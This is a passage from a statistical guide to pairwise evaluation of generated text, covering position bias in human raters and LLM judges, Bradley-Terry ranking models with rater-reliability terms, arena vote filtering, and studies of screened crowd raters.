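On a graded scale, the raw answers describe positions, so the company has to convert them to scores for X and Y before averaging. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a scale from −3, for "Response 1 is much better", to 3, for "Response 2 is much better". To get a score for X on this scale, the company reverses the sign when X came first and leaves it alone when X came second. Suppose four raters judge a pair:

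| Order | Raw answer | What the rater said | Score for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | −2 | The first is better | 2 |
| X first | −1 | The first is slightly better | 1 |
| X second | 2 | The second is better | 2 |
| X second | 1 | The second is slightly better | 1 |

All four raters prefer X, and its average score is 1.5. The raw answers average zero, which looks like a tie.

The raw average is still useful because it measures position bias. Suppose that X is better by q points and that raters lean toward the second position by s points. The raw answer then averages −q + s when X comes first and q + s when X comes second. In a balanced design, the raw answers therefore average s and the converted scores average q.

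Ties stay the same when the order is reversed, but special codes need care. Wang and colleagues recorded "Neither response is valid" as −100 and excluded those answers. If a program reversed the signs before excluding them, each would become +100, an enormous vote for X.

The company should also convert each rater's choice from a position (first or second) to the text shown there before it measures agreement. If five raters all prefer X but three see it first and two see it second, their raw choices split three to two. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people compare chatbot answers in a counterbalanced order. They got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 from the raw labels of people who read the answers, and they attribute this low value to the counterbalancing. Alpha was 0.23 for the same people's ratings of each answer, which did not depend on position.

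### A strong bias pulls the average toward 50%

The simple algebra can't be exactly right, because a system that wins 95% of judgments can't gain another 8 points by coming first. A more realistic model adds the position effect on the log-odds scale, as the Bradley-Terry model does with quality. If q is now the quality difference on that scale and b is the position effect, then

- ln(odds that X wins) = q + b when X comes first
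- ln(odds that X wins) = q − b when X comes second

With q = 1 and no position effect, X wins 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 73.1% of the time. With b = 0.5, it wins 81.8% when first and 62.2% when second, which averages 72.0%. The average is too low because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so X gains less from coming first than it loses from coming second. The error grows with the position effect:

| Position effect b | X first | X second | Balanced average |
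|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% |

In this model, balancing never changes which system wins, because the average is exactly 50% when the systems are equally good and above 50% for the better system otherwise. When the bias is small, the error is negligible. For example, a position effect that adds 3 points to the win rate in evenly matched pairs corresponds to a b of about 0.12 and lowers the 73.1% by less than 0.1 points.

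The company can correct the error by averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages. The log-odds of 81.8% and 62.2% are 1.5 and 0.5, which average to 1, or 73.1%. This works on totals but not on single pairs, because X will often win all or none of the two or three votes in one order, which makes the log-odds infinite. The average is also only approximate if the quality difference varies a lot from pair to pair. Ranking models with a position term can handle this by estimating the effects of quality and position together.

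### Raters who always click on one side

Suppose that 20% of raters always click on the left and the rest prefer X 70% of the time. X's share is

- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% when X is on the left
- 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% when X is on the right

The average is 66%. The one-sided raters gave half their votes to each system, which pulls X's share toward 50%. Averaging the log-odds barely helps, giving about 67%, because the error now comes from these raters rather than from the shape of the curve.

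The company can't tell from the totals what went wrong. It would see the same two percentages if every rater read the summaries, preferred X 66% of the time and leaned toward the left by 10 points. If the company knew that all the bias came from people who always click left, it could work out that they make up 76% − 56% = 20% of the raters and recover the 70%. But it would need evidence about individual raters to know that.

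In a worse case, 10% of raters always click left and another 10% always click right. X then gets 0.1 + 0.56 = 66% of the clicks in both positions, so the estimated position bias is zero even though a fifth of the raters ignored the summaries.

Raters therefore still need screening even when the order is swapped. Gold questions catch one-sided clicking if their right answers are spread over both sides, and so does counting how often each rater picks the left. If the one-sided clickers stay in, X's lead over 50% shrinks from 20 points to 16, and the company has to pay for about 56% more judgments to show that the lead isn't chance.

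### What studies have measured in people

There is very little evidence on how strong position bias is when people judge generated text. Many studies randomize or balance the order, then report only which system won.

In the best-controlled measurement, Broukhim and colleagues recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific and kept 94 after an attention check, which paired a sensible answer with a nonsensical one. Each person rated two chatbot answers to each of 20 prompts; 48 people read the answers and 46 heard them. The two answers came one after the other, and people scored each from 1 to 100 on a slider that didn't show the number.

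Raters who listened to the answers gave the second 2.6 points more than the first, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 4.7. The estimate for raters who read them was about half a point higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

A position effect of about 3 points would rarely change a clear preference. When readers said they preferred one answer, their two scores differed by 42 points on average. When they called a tie, the scores differed by 3.3 points, about the same as the position effect. The effect therefore matters mainly for close pairs, which are common when comparing two strong systems. The result may not apply to summaries shown side by side, where raters can read them in either order.

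Watts and colleagues found no clear preference for either position in a much larger study. Raters recruited through Karya, an Indian data company, judged 21,690 comparisons on smartphones, three raters to each. About 1,970 of these were repeats in reverse order. On average across the languages, the majority verdict stayed the same in more than 90% of the repeated pairs. Even if every changed verdict had favored the same position, that position would have won at most 55% of the time, a bias of 5 points.

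That limit applies to majority verdicts. Individual raters could be more biased, because two careful raters will outvote one who always picks Response A. If some raters saw both versions of a pair, they may also have remembered their first choice and repeated it, making the verdicts look more stable.

In two other datasets, raters chose the response in one position more often, but the cause is unclear. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected through the company Scale AI, raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of about 9,100 tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. That gap is too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may have favored the answer they saw later, or that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often. The helpfulness scores that raters gave each answer showed a similar gap, which fits both explanations.

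In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had a team of 15 trained annotators judge 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Leaving out ties, the annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgments on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and overall quality. If the order was random, that would be a large position bias. But if a program built the pairs from a fixed list of the five models, response A would always come from whichever model came earlier in the list, and the earlier models may have been better.

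### What an even split can show

A result of exactly 50% can be misleading too. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combined 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers from three collections of human preferences and report that people chose Response B almost exactly half the time. Three LLM judges chose it more often: GPT-5.1 in 53.1% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61.2% and Gemini 3 Flash in 52.1%.

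The researchers assigned the labels A and B at random after people had made their choices, so the 50% figure for people shows only that the random assignment worked. If everyone had picked the left-hand answer every time, about half of those answers would still have become Response B. The figures for the models do measure position bias, because the models saw the answers in the new order. Comparing the two is therefore not evidence that people are less biased than the models.

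Even if people had seen the answers in that order, the 50% would be only their average. A quarter of them might always choose the first answer and another quarter the second, and the biases would cancel out. Biases can also cancel out within one rater, who might favor the first answer on long texts and the second on short ones. The company can find biases that differ between raters by counting each rater's choices separately, but it has to repeat pairs to find biases that vary within one rater.

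An LLM judge can have almost no overall preference for either position and still change many of its verdicts when the order is reversed. Mikhailov and colleagues had twelve models judge pairs in both orders. One of them, Qwen3-32B, chose the text shown first both times in 4.9% of cases and the text shown second both times in 5.7%. But it changed 32% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, many of them to or from a tie.

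### How LLM judges differ

Researchers know far more about position bias in LLM judges than in human raters, largely because LLM judges are easier to test. A model that gets each comparison as a separate request can't remember seeing the pair in the other order, and the second judgment costs little.

Order has affected many of the models tested more strongly than the people in the studies above. On average, the twelve model judges in *PRIMEAPE* picked whichever text came first in both orders in 15.0% of cases, and whichever came second in 4.2%. The seven models that Gao and colleagues tested on English-to-Chinese translation changed about a third of their judgments when the order changed. Models also differ widely. In *PRIMEAPE*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 87% of their verdicts when the order changed, but Qwen2.5-7B kept only 31%.

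The bias can vary between runs of the same model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) looked at 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts. The models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run. One model chose it 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day, so a correction based on one run might not suit the next.

The paper also notes that a model that always picks the first text will give any two systems 50% each, which is the most extreme case of the dilution problem. It therefore calculates a second score using only the items on which the model chose the same text in both orders. The company could do the same with an LLM judge by making 400 requests for its 200 pairs. It should then report how many pairs it dropped, because these are often the close ones, and a win rate based on the rest will exaggerate how often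 readers would notice a difference between X and Y.

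## Ranking models that estimate rater reliability and position bias

A ranking model can estimate position bias and rater reliability from the votes, along with the systems' scores. This helps researchers who inherit a finished set of votes, because they cannot counterbalance the order in which raters saw the texts or add gold questions to the task.

The starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that the higher-scoring system wins depends only on the gap q between the two scores. That probability is f(q) = 1/(1 + e^−q). If X's score is 1 above Y's, the model predicts that X wins f(1) = 73.1% of the time, whoever the rater is and whichever position X appears in.

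### A term for position

Davidson and Beaver proposed a version with a position effect in 1977, which Butler and Whelan (2000) describe in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. It multiplies the strength of whichever text comes first by a number γ:

P(first text wins) = γπ₁ / (γπ₁ + π₂)

Here π is e raised to the power of a text's score. The position effect b on the log-odds scale, described earlier, is ln γ. With b = 0.5, X again wins 81.8% of the time when shown first and 62.2% when shown second.

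The program fits the scores as before and chooses γ so that the predicted number of wins for the text shown first equals the actual number. In the earlier example, X won 68% of judgments when it came first and 52% when it came second. This gives q = 0.42 and b = 0.34, so X would win 60.3% of the time without position bias.

In a balanced design, the plain average of 60% is as good as the model's estimate. The position term helps when one system is shown first more often than the other. If X came first in 800 of 1,000 comparisons, its raw share would be 64.8%, but the model would still give 60.3%.

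If X always came first, the votes could not separate q from b. They can when three systems always appear in the same order, because the log-odds for X against Y plus the log-odds for Y against Z exceed those for X against Z by exactly b. This works only if the scores add up as the model assumes, and any departure would look like position bias.

The position-bias term is easy to use because standard software, such as the package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), includes it. Its main weakness is that it assumes every rater has the same bias.

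### CrowdBT: raters who report the reverse

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added a term for each rater's reliability. Their model, CrowdBT, assumes that every comparison has a true outcome, which follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities. A rater reports that outcome with probability η and its reverse otherwise:

P(rater picks X) = η f(q) + (1 − η) f(−q)

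A rater with η = 0.8 picks X with probability 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 63.9%. If η is 0.5, the probability is always 50%, whatever the scores are, so that rater's votes don't affect the scores. If η is close to 0, a vote for X counts as evidence that X is the worse text.

Fitting the model therefore estimates the trust weights, so they don't have to be set beforehand. When two texts have equal scores, a vote moves them apart in proportion to 2η − 1, the same linear weight that Li and Yu derived from their error bound, so a vote from a rater with η = 0.8 counts 0.6 times as much as one from a perfect rater.

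Chen and colleagues tested CrowdBT on 12,728 comparisons in which 624 people on CrowdFlower chose the harder of two passages to read. CrowdBT's scores put 69.8% of passage pairs in the same order as the official reading grades, compared with 68.2% for Bradley-Terry. The gain is small, perhaps because these raters were mostly good. In a simulation where η averaged 0.67, CrowdBT ordered 87% of pairs correctly and Bradley-Terry 80%.

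### Scaling a rater's sensitivity

In CrowdBT, a rater with η = 0.8 gets at least a fifth of comparisons wrong, however obvious the answer is. Many people instead miss small differences and notice large ones. Sensitivity models represent this by multiplying the gap by a number a for each rater:

P(rater picks X) = f(a × q)

With a = 0.5, the rater picks X 62.2% of the time when the gap is 1, which is close to the CrowdBT figure. When the gap is 4, the same rater picks X 88.1% of the time, compared with 78.9% under CrowdBT.

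*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that estimating each rater's sensitivity gives more precise scores than treating raters as equal, provided that their sensitivities differ. The proof assumes independent votes, a correct model and plenty of data, so it doesn't show how well the method works with 20 votes per rater.

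Chen and colleagues also tried a related model on the reading passages, in which each rater has a different amount of noise. It got 68.6% of pairs right, more than Bradley-Terry but fewer than CrowdBT. Occasional careless answers may describe those raters slightly better than a poor ability to tell passages apart, but the difference is too small to be sure.

### FactorBT: quality or position

FactorBT, from Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, combines reliability with position bias. It assumes that a rater answers from quality some of the time and from an irrelevant feature, such as position, the rest of the time:

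P(rater picks X) = w f(q) + (1 − w) f(r × x)

Here w is the share of answers based on quality, x is 1 if X comes first and −1 if it comes second, and r is the strength of the rater's habit. Suppose a rater judges by quality 80% of the time and otherwise picks the first text with probability 95%. She picks X with probability 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 77.5% when it comes first, and 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 59.5% when it comes second.

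The models differ most on clear pairs:

| Model | Rater | Gap of 1, X first | Gap of 1, X second | Gap of 4, X first | Gap of 4, X second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Anyone | 73.1% | 73.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Position term | Anyone, b = 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| CrowdBT | η = 0.8 | 63.9% | 63.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Sensitivity | a = 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
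| FactorBT | w = 0.8, favors first | 77.5% | 59.5% | 97.6% | 79.6% |

The position term represents a slight preference for one position that disappears when one text is much better. In FactorBT, a rater sometimes chooses without reading, and so sometimes misses even an obviously better text when it is shown second.

Like an error table, FactorBT gives more weight to votes that go against a rater's habit. When two texts have equal scores, this rater's vote for the second text moves the scores 98% as far as a perfect rater's vote would, and her vote for the first text moves them only 68% as far. CrowdBT does not model position, so it would give both votes a weight of 0.8.

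### Tests with raters who always choose the first text

Bugakova and colleagues tested FactorBT on the same reading data, which by their count contain 13,856 comparisons of 490 passages by 624 raters. They added simulated raters who always called the first passage harder, with at most one simulated rater for every real one. Each simulated rater made 22 comparisons, the average for a real rater.

Only FactorBT's accuracy held steady as the simulated raters were added. It was also the most accurate method without them, which the researchers take as a sign that the real raters had some position bias too.

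The simulated raters matched FactorBT's assumptions exactly, so the test favored it. CrowdBT's failure is more surprising. If the order is random, a rater who always picks the first text should end up with η near 0.5 and lose all influence. But with only 22 votes, the estimate of η can be far from 0.5 by chance. Raters with this habit also agree with one another whenever they see a pair in the same order, which can make them look reliable.

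The researchers then compared pages of search results, using 194 raters on Toloka, a crowdsourcing site then owned by Yandex. In the first test, raters chose between Google's first page of results and Yandex's fifth page for 133 queries, so Google should have won. The score was the average predicted chance that the better page would win. FactorBT's score stayed steady as the researchers added simulated raters who always chose the left-hand page. The other methods' scores changed, though Bradley-Terry still favored Google throughout, while CrowdBT sometimes did not.

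The second test compared Yandex's first page with Google results made worse by altering the query, for example from "Tom and Jerry" to "Tom". This time half the simulated raters always chose the left-hand page and the other half always chose Yandex. Only FactorBT and CrowdBT picked the right winner, and CrowdBT was steadier even though it has no bias term.

Bugakova and colleagues do not explain this result. One possible reason is that Yandex was the better system in this test, so raters who always chose it were always right. CrowdBT would have estimated that these raters were reliable because they appeared accurate, while FactorBT could have attributed their choices to brand loyalty. If so, CrowdBT did well because the simulated bias happened to favor the better system.

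The test also shows a limit to correcting for features. Position varies between comparisons, but Yandex's page design always appeared with Yandex's results, so their effects on the votes can't be separated.

### am-ELO on arena votes

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, applied a sensitivity model to votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. The data contained 33,000 votes from 13,000 internet addresses, or about 2.5 per address, cast between April and June 2023.

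That is far too few to judge individual voters, so the researchers kept only those with at least 50 votes. This left 42 voters, who had cast 4,321 votes on 20 models. The minimum excluded 87% of the votes and more than 99% of the voters. The remaining 42 may not be typical, since few visitors return that often.

The model predicted votes slightly better than a fit that treated all raters as equal. The probability that it gave a randomly chosen win a higher predicted chance of winning than a randomly chosen loss was 0.758, compared with 0.750 for the equal-rater fit and 0.5 for guessing. The first two figures each had a spread of about 0.007, nearly as large as the gain. The overall ranking barely changed.

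Liu and colleagues then corrupted the votes of up to half the raters. In different tests, they reversed the votes, turned them all into ties, changed each win at random to a tie or a loss, or combined these changes. Turning all the votes into ties hardly affected any method's ranking. In the other tests, am-ELO's ranking had about 30% as many inconsistencies as the other methods' rankings. Nearly all the corrupted raters got a negative sensitivity, so they were easy to identify.

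Careless raters would be harder to catch. Someone who clicks at random picks the better model about half the time and should have a sensitivity near zero. The "random" raters in this test, however, never kept an original win, so their votes tended to go against the better model. The test shows that am-ELO can find raters who are consistently wrong, but it is weaker evidence that am-ELO can find those who don't pay attention.

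### How many votes each rater needs

Close comparisons reveal little about a rater. If two texts are almost equally good, a careful rater and a careless one both split their votes nearly evenly. Suppose a rater's η is 0.8, the systems' scores are already known, and the requester wants a 95% margin of error of 0.1 on η:

| How often the better text should win | Votes needed from the rater |
|---|---|
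| 98% (a gap of 4) | About 70 |
| 73% (a gap of 1) | About 415 |
| 58% | About 3,700 |

The last row is realistic for an arena. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top-ranked model on Arena won only 58% of the time against the 20th-ranked model. Hardly anyone casts the thousands of votes needed to measure a rater's reliability from such close matchups. Gold pairs with obvious answers require far fewer votes.

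Rough estimates of individual raters can still improve a ranking because their errors partly cancel out. CrowdBT improved the ranking on the reading data with about 20 votes per rater. But such rough estimates are a poor basis for banning or paying someone. Bugakova and colleagues also simulated data from their own model, with about 40 votes per rater. FactorBT's estimated scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true scores, but its estimates of the raters' habits had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true habits.

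Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the number of judgments needed by using a program that chose the most informative rater and pair each time. On the reading data, it reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the judgments. But if the best accuracy was about 70%, the program's accuracy was only about 63%, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

### Weak links between systems

Scores depend on the whole network of comparisons. Suppose the company adds two older systems, V and W. X and Y have each won some comparisons with the other, and so have V and W, but X and Y won all three comparisons with V and W. Moving X and Y further above V and W always makes those three results more probable, so the program never converges on a finite gap.

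Butler and Whelan give the general rule, which Ford proved in 1957. The scores are finite only if the systems cannot be divided into two groups where one group won every comparison with the other. Similarly, the estimated position effect would be infinite if raters chose the first text in every comparison.

Chen and colleagues solve this by adding an imaginary text that wins once and loses once against every real one, with a weight that the requester chooses. This makes the scores finite but adds no evidence about the real texts. Suppose the only link between the old and new systems is four comparisons of Y with V, of which Y won three. The estimated gap is ln 3 = 1.10, with a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 3.4, which corresponds to a true win rate for Y between 24% and 97%. One careless rater might also have supplied most of those votes.

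### Scores that flip

Sensitivity models can fit the votes equally well with the ranking reversed, because multiplying every score and every sensitivity by −1 leaves the product a × q unchanged. CrowdBT has the same symmetry, since reversing the scores and replacing η with 1 − η doesn't change the fit. Dawid-Skene can also flip in this way.

Liu and colleagues prevent this by requiring the sensitivities to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most raters are sound. Without that rule, five runs from random starting points produced two rankings in one direction and three in the other. CrowdBT starts by treating every rater as perfect, which usually leads to the right solution. Chen and colleagues' simulations show when it does not:

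| Average η | Bradley-Terry | CrowdBT, starting with perfect raters | CrowdBT, starting with results on five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

The percentages are the share of item pairs ranked in the right order. When most raters reported the reverse of the truth, CrowdBT produced a nearly reversed ranking. Testing each rater on five gold pairs corrected this. Five answers give only a very rough measure of a rater's reliability, but they were enough here because they only had to establish which end of the ranking was the top.

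That many bad raters would be unusual, but unclear instructions could have the same effect if, for instance, most raters thought they should pick the easier passage. FactorBT's ranking can't flip because the model never treats a vote for one passage as evidence for the other. For the same reason, it can't recover useful information from a rater who misunderstood the question.

### What public arenas do

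Arena filters voters but doesn't appear to weight them. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, on September 17, 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns because it considered such votes arbitrary. In January 2026, Arena started applying its filters more consistently, which changed the rankings only slightly.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes how Arena reweights votes so that showing some models more often than others doesn't distort the scores. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. LMArena's released ranking code fits the Bradley-Terry model, with optional terms for features such as style. None of these documents describes a reliability score for individual voters, which makes sense if most visitors vote only a few times.

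Arena has added a position term, which is Davidson and Beaver's idea, but only for votes from one source. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. It found that people in these comparisons favored the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. When Arena began counting these votes on May 12, it added a term for each bias to the fit for its text, vision, search and document rankings.

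Filtering matters because a few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. They chose the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would be much less likely to change the top model. Still, a filter's exact rules could affect which model ranks first, even if the rest of the ranking hardly changes.

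### When the plain model is enough

When raters compare only two systems, X and Y, these models can't estimate a rater's reliability from the systems' scores. The votes determine only the product of the rater's sensitivity and X's advantage (a × q), so a rater who picks X 55% of the time might be weakly sensitive to a large advantage or fully sensitive to a small one.

Scoring every summary separately doesn't solve this, because raters compare each summary only with its rival for the same article, so the 200 pairs aren't connected to one another. The company should show each pair in both orders, use gold questions to screen raters, and report X's win rate.

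The plain model is often enough for ranking several systems too. If raters see a random mix of pairs in balanced order, careless ones pull every win rate toward 50% by the same proportion. This shrinks the measured gaps between systems but doesn't change their expected order.

The ranking can change if careless raters are concentrated on certain comparisons. Suppose attentive raters would prefer both X and Z to Y 70% of the time. If people clicking at random cast half of the votes comparing X with Y and none of those comparing Z with Y, X will win 60% of its comparisons and Z will win 70%. The plain model will then rank Z above X, although they are equally good. Assigning raters to pairs at random prevents this in a new study. In existing data, a reliability term can help correct it, provided the same raters also judged other pairs.

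Before relying on such a term, the company can fit the model to most of the votes and see how well it predicts the rest. If it predicts no better than Bradley-Terry with a position term, the company has no reason to use the more complicated ranking.

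## How well screened crowds judge generated text

A rater who passes a set of gold questions may still judge other texts poorly. To find out, a requester has to compare the rater's judgments with something established separately, such as who wrote a text or what specialists found in it. Two studies from 2021 made such comparisons using GPT-2 and GPT-3. Today's models write far better, so the scores are out of date, but the way people read and rate for pay has probably changed less.

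### Story ratings on Mechanical Turk

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveys 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, puns, metaphors and other open-ended writing. Raters most often scored texts from 1 to 5, usually with three raters per text. In 32 of the papers the researchers didn't state what qualifications raters needed, and in 35 they didn't state the pay. Only 11 papers mentioned restricting the task to English-speaking countries or testing raters' English, although every text was in English.

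Karpinska and her coauthors then tried this common design. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a Reddit user, and had GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. No story was longer than 150 words. Three raters scored each one for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences but often strayed from the prompt, so the human stories should have won easily on coherence and relevance.

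The researchers first tested the usual entry requirements, using only the human stories and new raters each time:

| Who could take part | Average coherence score | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 3.92 | 0.02 |
| Raters with over 90% of past work accepted | 4.07 | 0.06 |
| The same, with at least 1,000 accepted tasks | 3.85 | 0.08 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries | 4.11 | 0.14 |

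The full set of requirements helped, but agreement stayed low as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Requiring a 99% acceptance rate and 10,000 past tasks barely changed the number of hasty raters. Requesters rarely rejected work, so an estimated 95% of raters on the site had an acceptance rate of 98% or more.

The researchers repeated the test on two more days with the full requirements and new raters. Agreement on coherence was 0.14 on the first day, −0.03 on the second and 0.13 on the third. The average relevance score for the same stories was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third.

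Many raters worked too fast. Mechanical Turk's recorded times didn't show this, because people accepted several tasks at once and each task was timed from when it was accepted. One rater seemed to spend six minutes per story, but the gaps between submissions averaged 22 seconds. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people whose median time was under 40 seconds. Removing these people from the second day's data raised the coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the 4.38 that three English teachers gave the same stories.

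The crowd then rated GPT-2's stories, and so did the teachers. The table shows how far the human stories scored above GPT-2's:

| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, different people for each kind of story | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Crowd, both stories shown together | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

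The top row gives ranges because raters scored the human stories differently on different days. Depending on the day, a researcher could have concluded that GPT-2 wrote about as well as people. When raters saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt, the gap in their ratings was about two thirds as large as the gap in the teachers' ratings.

This suggests that the teachers' advantage came only partly from expertise. The same three teachers scored both sets of stories, a week apart, so their strictness largely canceled out. In the crowd's separate tests, different people scored each set, so differences in strictness affected the comparison. Showing the stories together removed that problem without requiring more skilled raters.

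The teachers read differently from the crowd. They spent 70 seconds per human story and 87 seconds per GPT-2 story, slowing down because they tried to work out what the author of a confused passage had meant. Crowd raters sped up, from 135 seconds per human story to 92 per GPT-2 story. The teachers also reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, while most crowd raters rated only one or two.

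Even so, the teachers agreed little with one another. Their alpha for coherence was 0.14 on human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's, and for likability it was slightly below zero. Two of them met to discuss 60 ratings on which they had differed most. In about a fifth of these, one of them no longer agreed with their own earlier score. They reached a consensus on 80%.

Karpinska and colleagues recommend using experts where possible, partly because the price difference was small. Three ratings on each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 from the teachers, whom the researchers knew personally, and $262.50 from certified teachers hired on the freelance site Upwork. The Upwork teachers also rated the human stories higher on everything except grammar.

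### Telling human writing from machine writing

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked people on Mechanical Turk to decide whether a person or a machine had written a text, a task with a known answer. Each rater read five stories, news articles or recipes and marked each one as definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine or definitely machine. All had at least 1,000 accepted tasks and a 95% acceptance rate, and the researchers threw out the work of anyone whose written explanations were copied, vague or off the point.

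The 780 remaining raters correctly distinguished human text from GPT-2 text 57.9% of the time and from GPT-3 text 49.9% of the time, where random guessing would score 50%. About half of their answers were "definitely" in both cases, so they were no less confident with GPT-3, even though they did no better than chance.

The researchers then tested three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new raters. The first added advice to the instructions, such as to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar. The second gave raters three practice texts and then revealed the answers with explanations, much like visible gold. The third used pairs of practice texts, one written by a human and one by a machine.

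| Training | Accuracy with GPT-3 | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Advice | 52% | 49% |
| Practice texts | 55% | 65% |
| Practice pairs | 53% | 53% |

Only the practice texts produced a significant gain, and only when the researchers pooled all three kinds of writing. That training raised confidence by 15 points but accuracy by only 5, which is a problem for a requester who plans to trust confident answers.

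A perfect judge of recipes couldn't tell GPT-3's from a person's if they were equally good, so failing to identify the author doesn't show that raters judge quality badly. The raters' explanations are better evidence that they were reading superficially. In a sample of 150 explanations from untrained raters, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned what the text meant. Some raters cited grammar mistakes as proof of a human author, and others cited them as proof of a machine. After practice texts, reasons about meaning rose to 50%, so training changed what people looked at but barely improved their answers.

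### Finding twelve raters among two hundred

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tried to find people who were already good at judging summaries, rather than use the cheaper option of a brief training session. They put 200 Mechanical Turk raters through two stages of screening. All 200 lived in the United States and had more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 99%.

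In the qualification stage, raters studied examples, summarized the instructions in their own words, and read three documents with a summary of each. They answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary, including whether it was grammatical, whether everything in it appeared in the document, and whether it covered the most important points. The last document came with a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which 62 raters failed to follow despite their records. Only 8 raters matched all of the researchers' answers, and another 18 made one mistake, the most allowed.

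These 26 could go on to an endurance stage of ten batches. Each batch had a document and four summaries to score from 1 to 10 for how well they covered the important points. The stage took about an hour, and 12 people finished it. Finding these 12 cost $514, or about $43 each.

Eight of the 12 then completed a final task of 30 batches. For each summary, they scored how much of its information also appeared in a reference summary, and how much of the reference's information appeared in it. The researchers gave the same task to 276 raters who hadn't been through the stages, then tried to improve those ratings with statistical methods. They also hired eight people through CloudResearch, a service that vets raters.

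| Raters | Agreement (alpha) | Batches covered |
|---|---|---|
| 276 without the two stages | 0.08 | 30 of 30 |
| The same, using medians of groups of five | 0.19 | not reported |
| The best 19% according to MACE | 0.38 | 30 of 30 |
| The best 8% according to MACE | 0.75 | 18 of 30 |
| Eight from the two stages | 0.53 | 30 of 30 |
| Eight from CloudResearch | 0.51 | 30 of 30 |

MACE, the model that separates answering from "spamming", could produce higher agreement than the two stages, but only by leaving 12 batches with no ratings and the rest with little more than one rater each. It also scores raters partly by their agreement with others, so some of the agreement among those it keeps results from the selection itself. Dropping raters who worked too fast or finished fewer than three batches left 25 people and hardly changed their agreement. Recruiting in advance was also cheaper. Zhang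 and colleagues put the cost per rater at $27 for their own recruits, $31 for CloudResearch and $175 for MACE, which would discard most of the work the company paid for.

The recruits agreed with each other more than specialists did. When three researchers in text generation did the endurance task, the kappa for pairs of them reached only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the best pair of recruits.

### Consistent raters and correct raters

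High agreement means that raters are measuring the same thing, but it doesn't identify what that thing is. If the scores of any two raters correlate at r, and the rest of their variation is independent, the average of k raters correlates with whatever they have in common at

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

If we treat the recruits' alpha of 0.53 as r, the average of all eight recruits' scores would correlate at 0.95 with whatever their judgments have in common. That could be a careful reading of the content or a habit of looking for matching words. Raters who skim for matching words would agree very closely, but they would all give a high score to a summary in which the council "rejected" the bridge it had approved.

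Zhang and colleagues compared three groups of crowd raters with experts on 50 questions. The correlation with expert judgments was 0.03 for their own recruits, 0.10 for raters selected with MACE and 0.08 for those from CloudResearch. For GPT-4's scores, it was 0.83.

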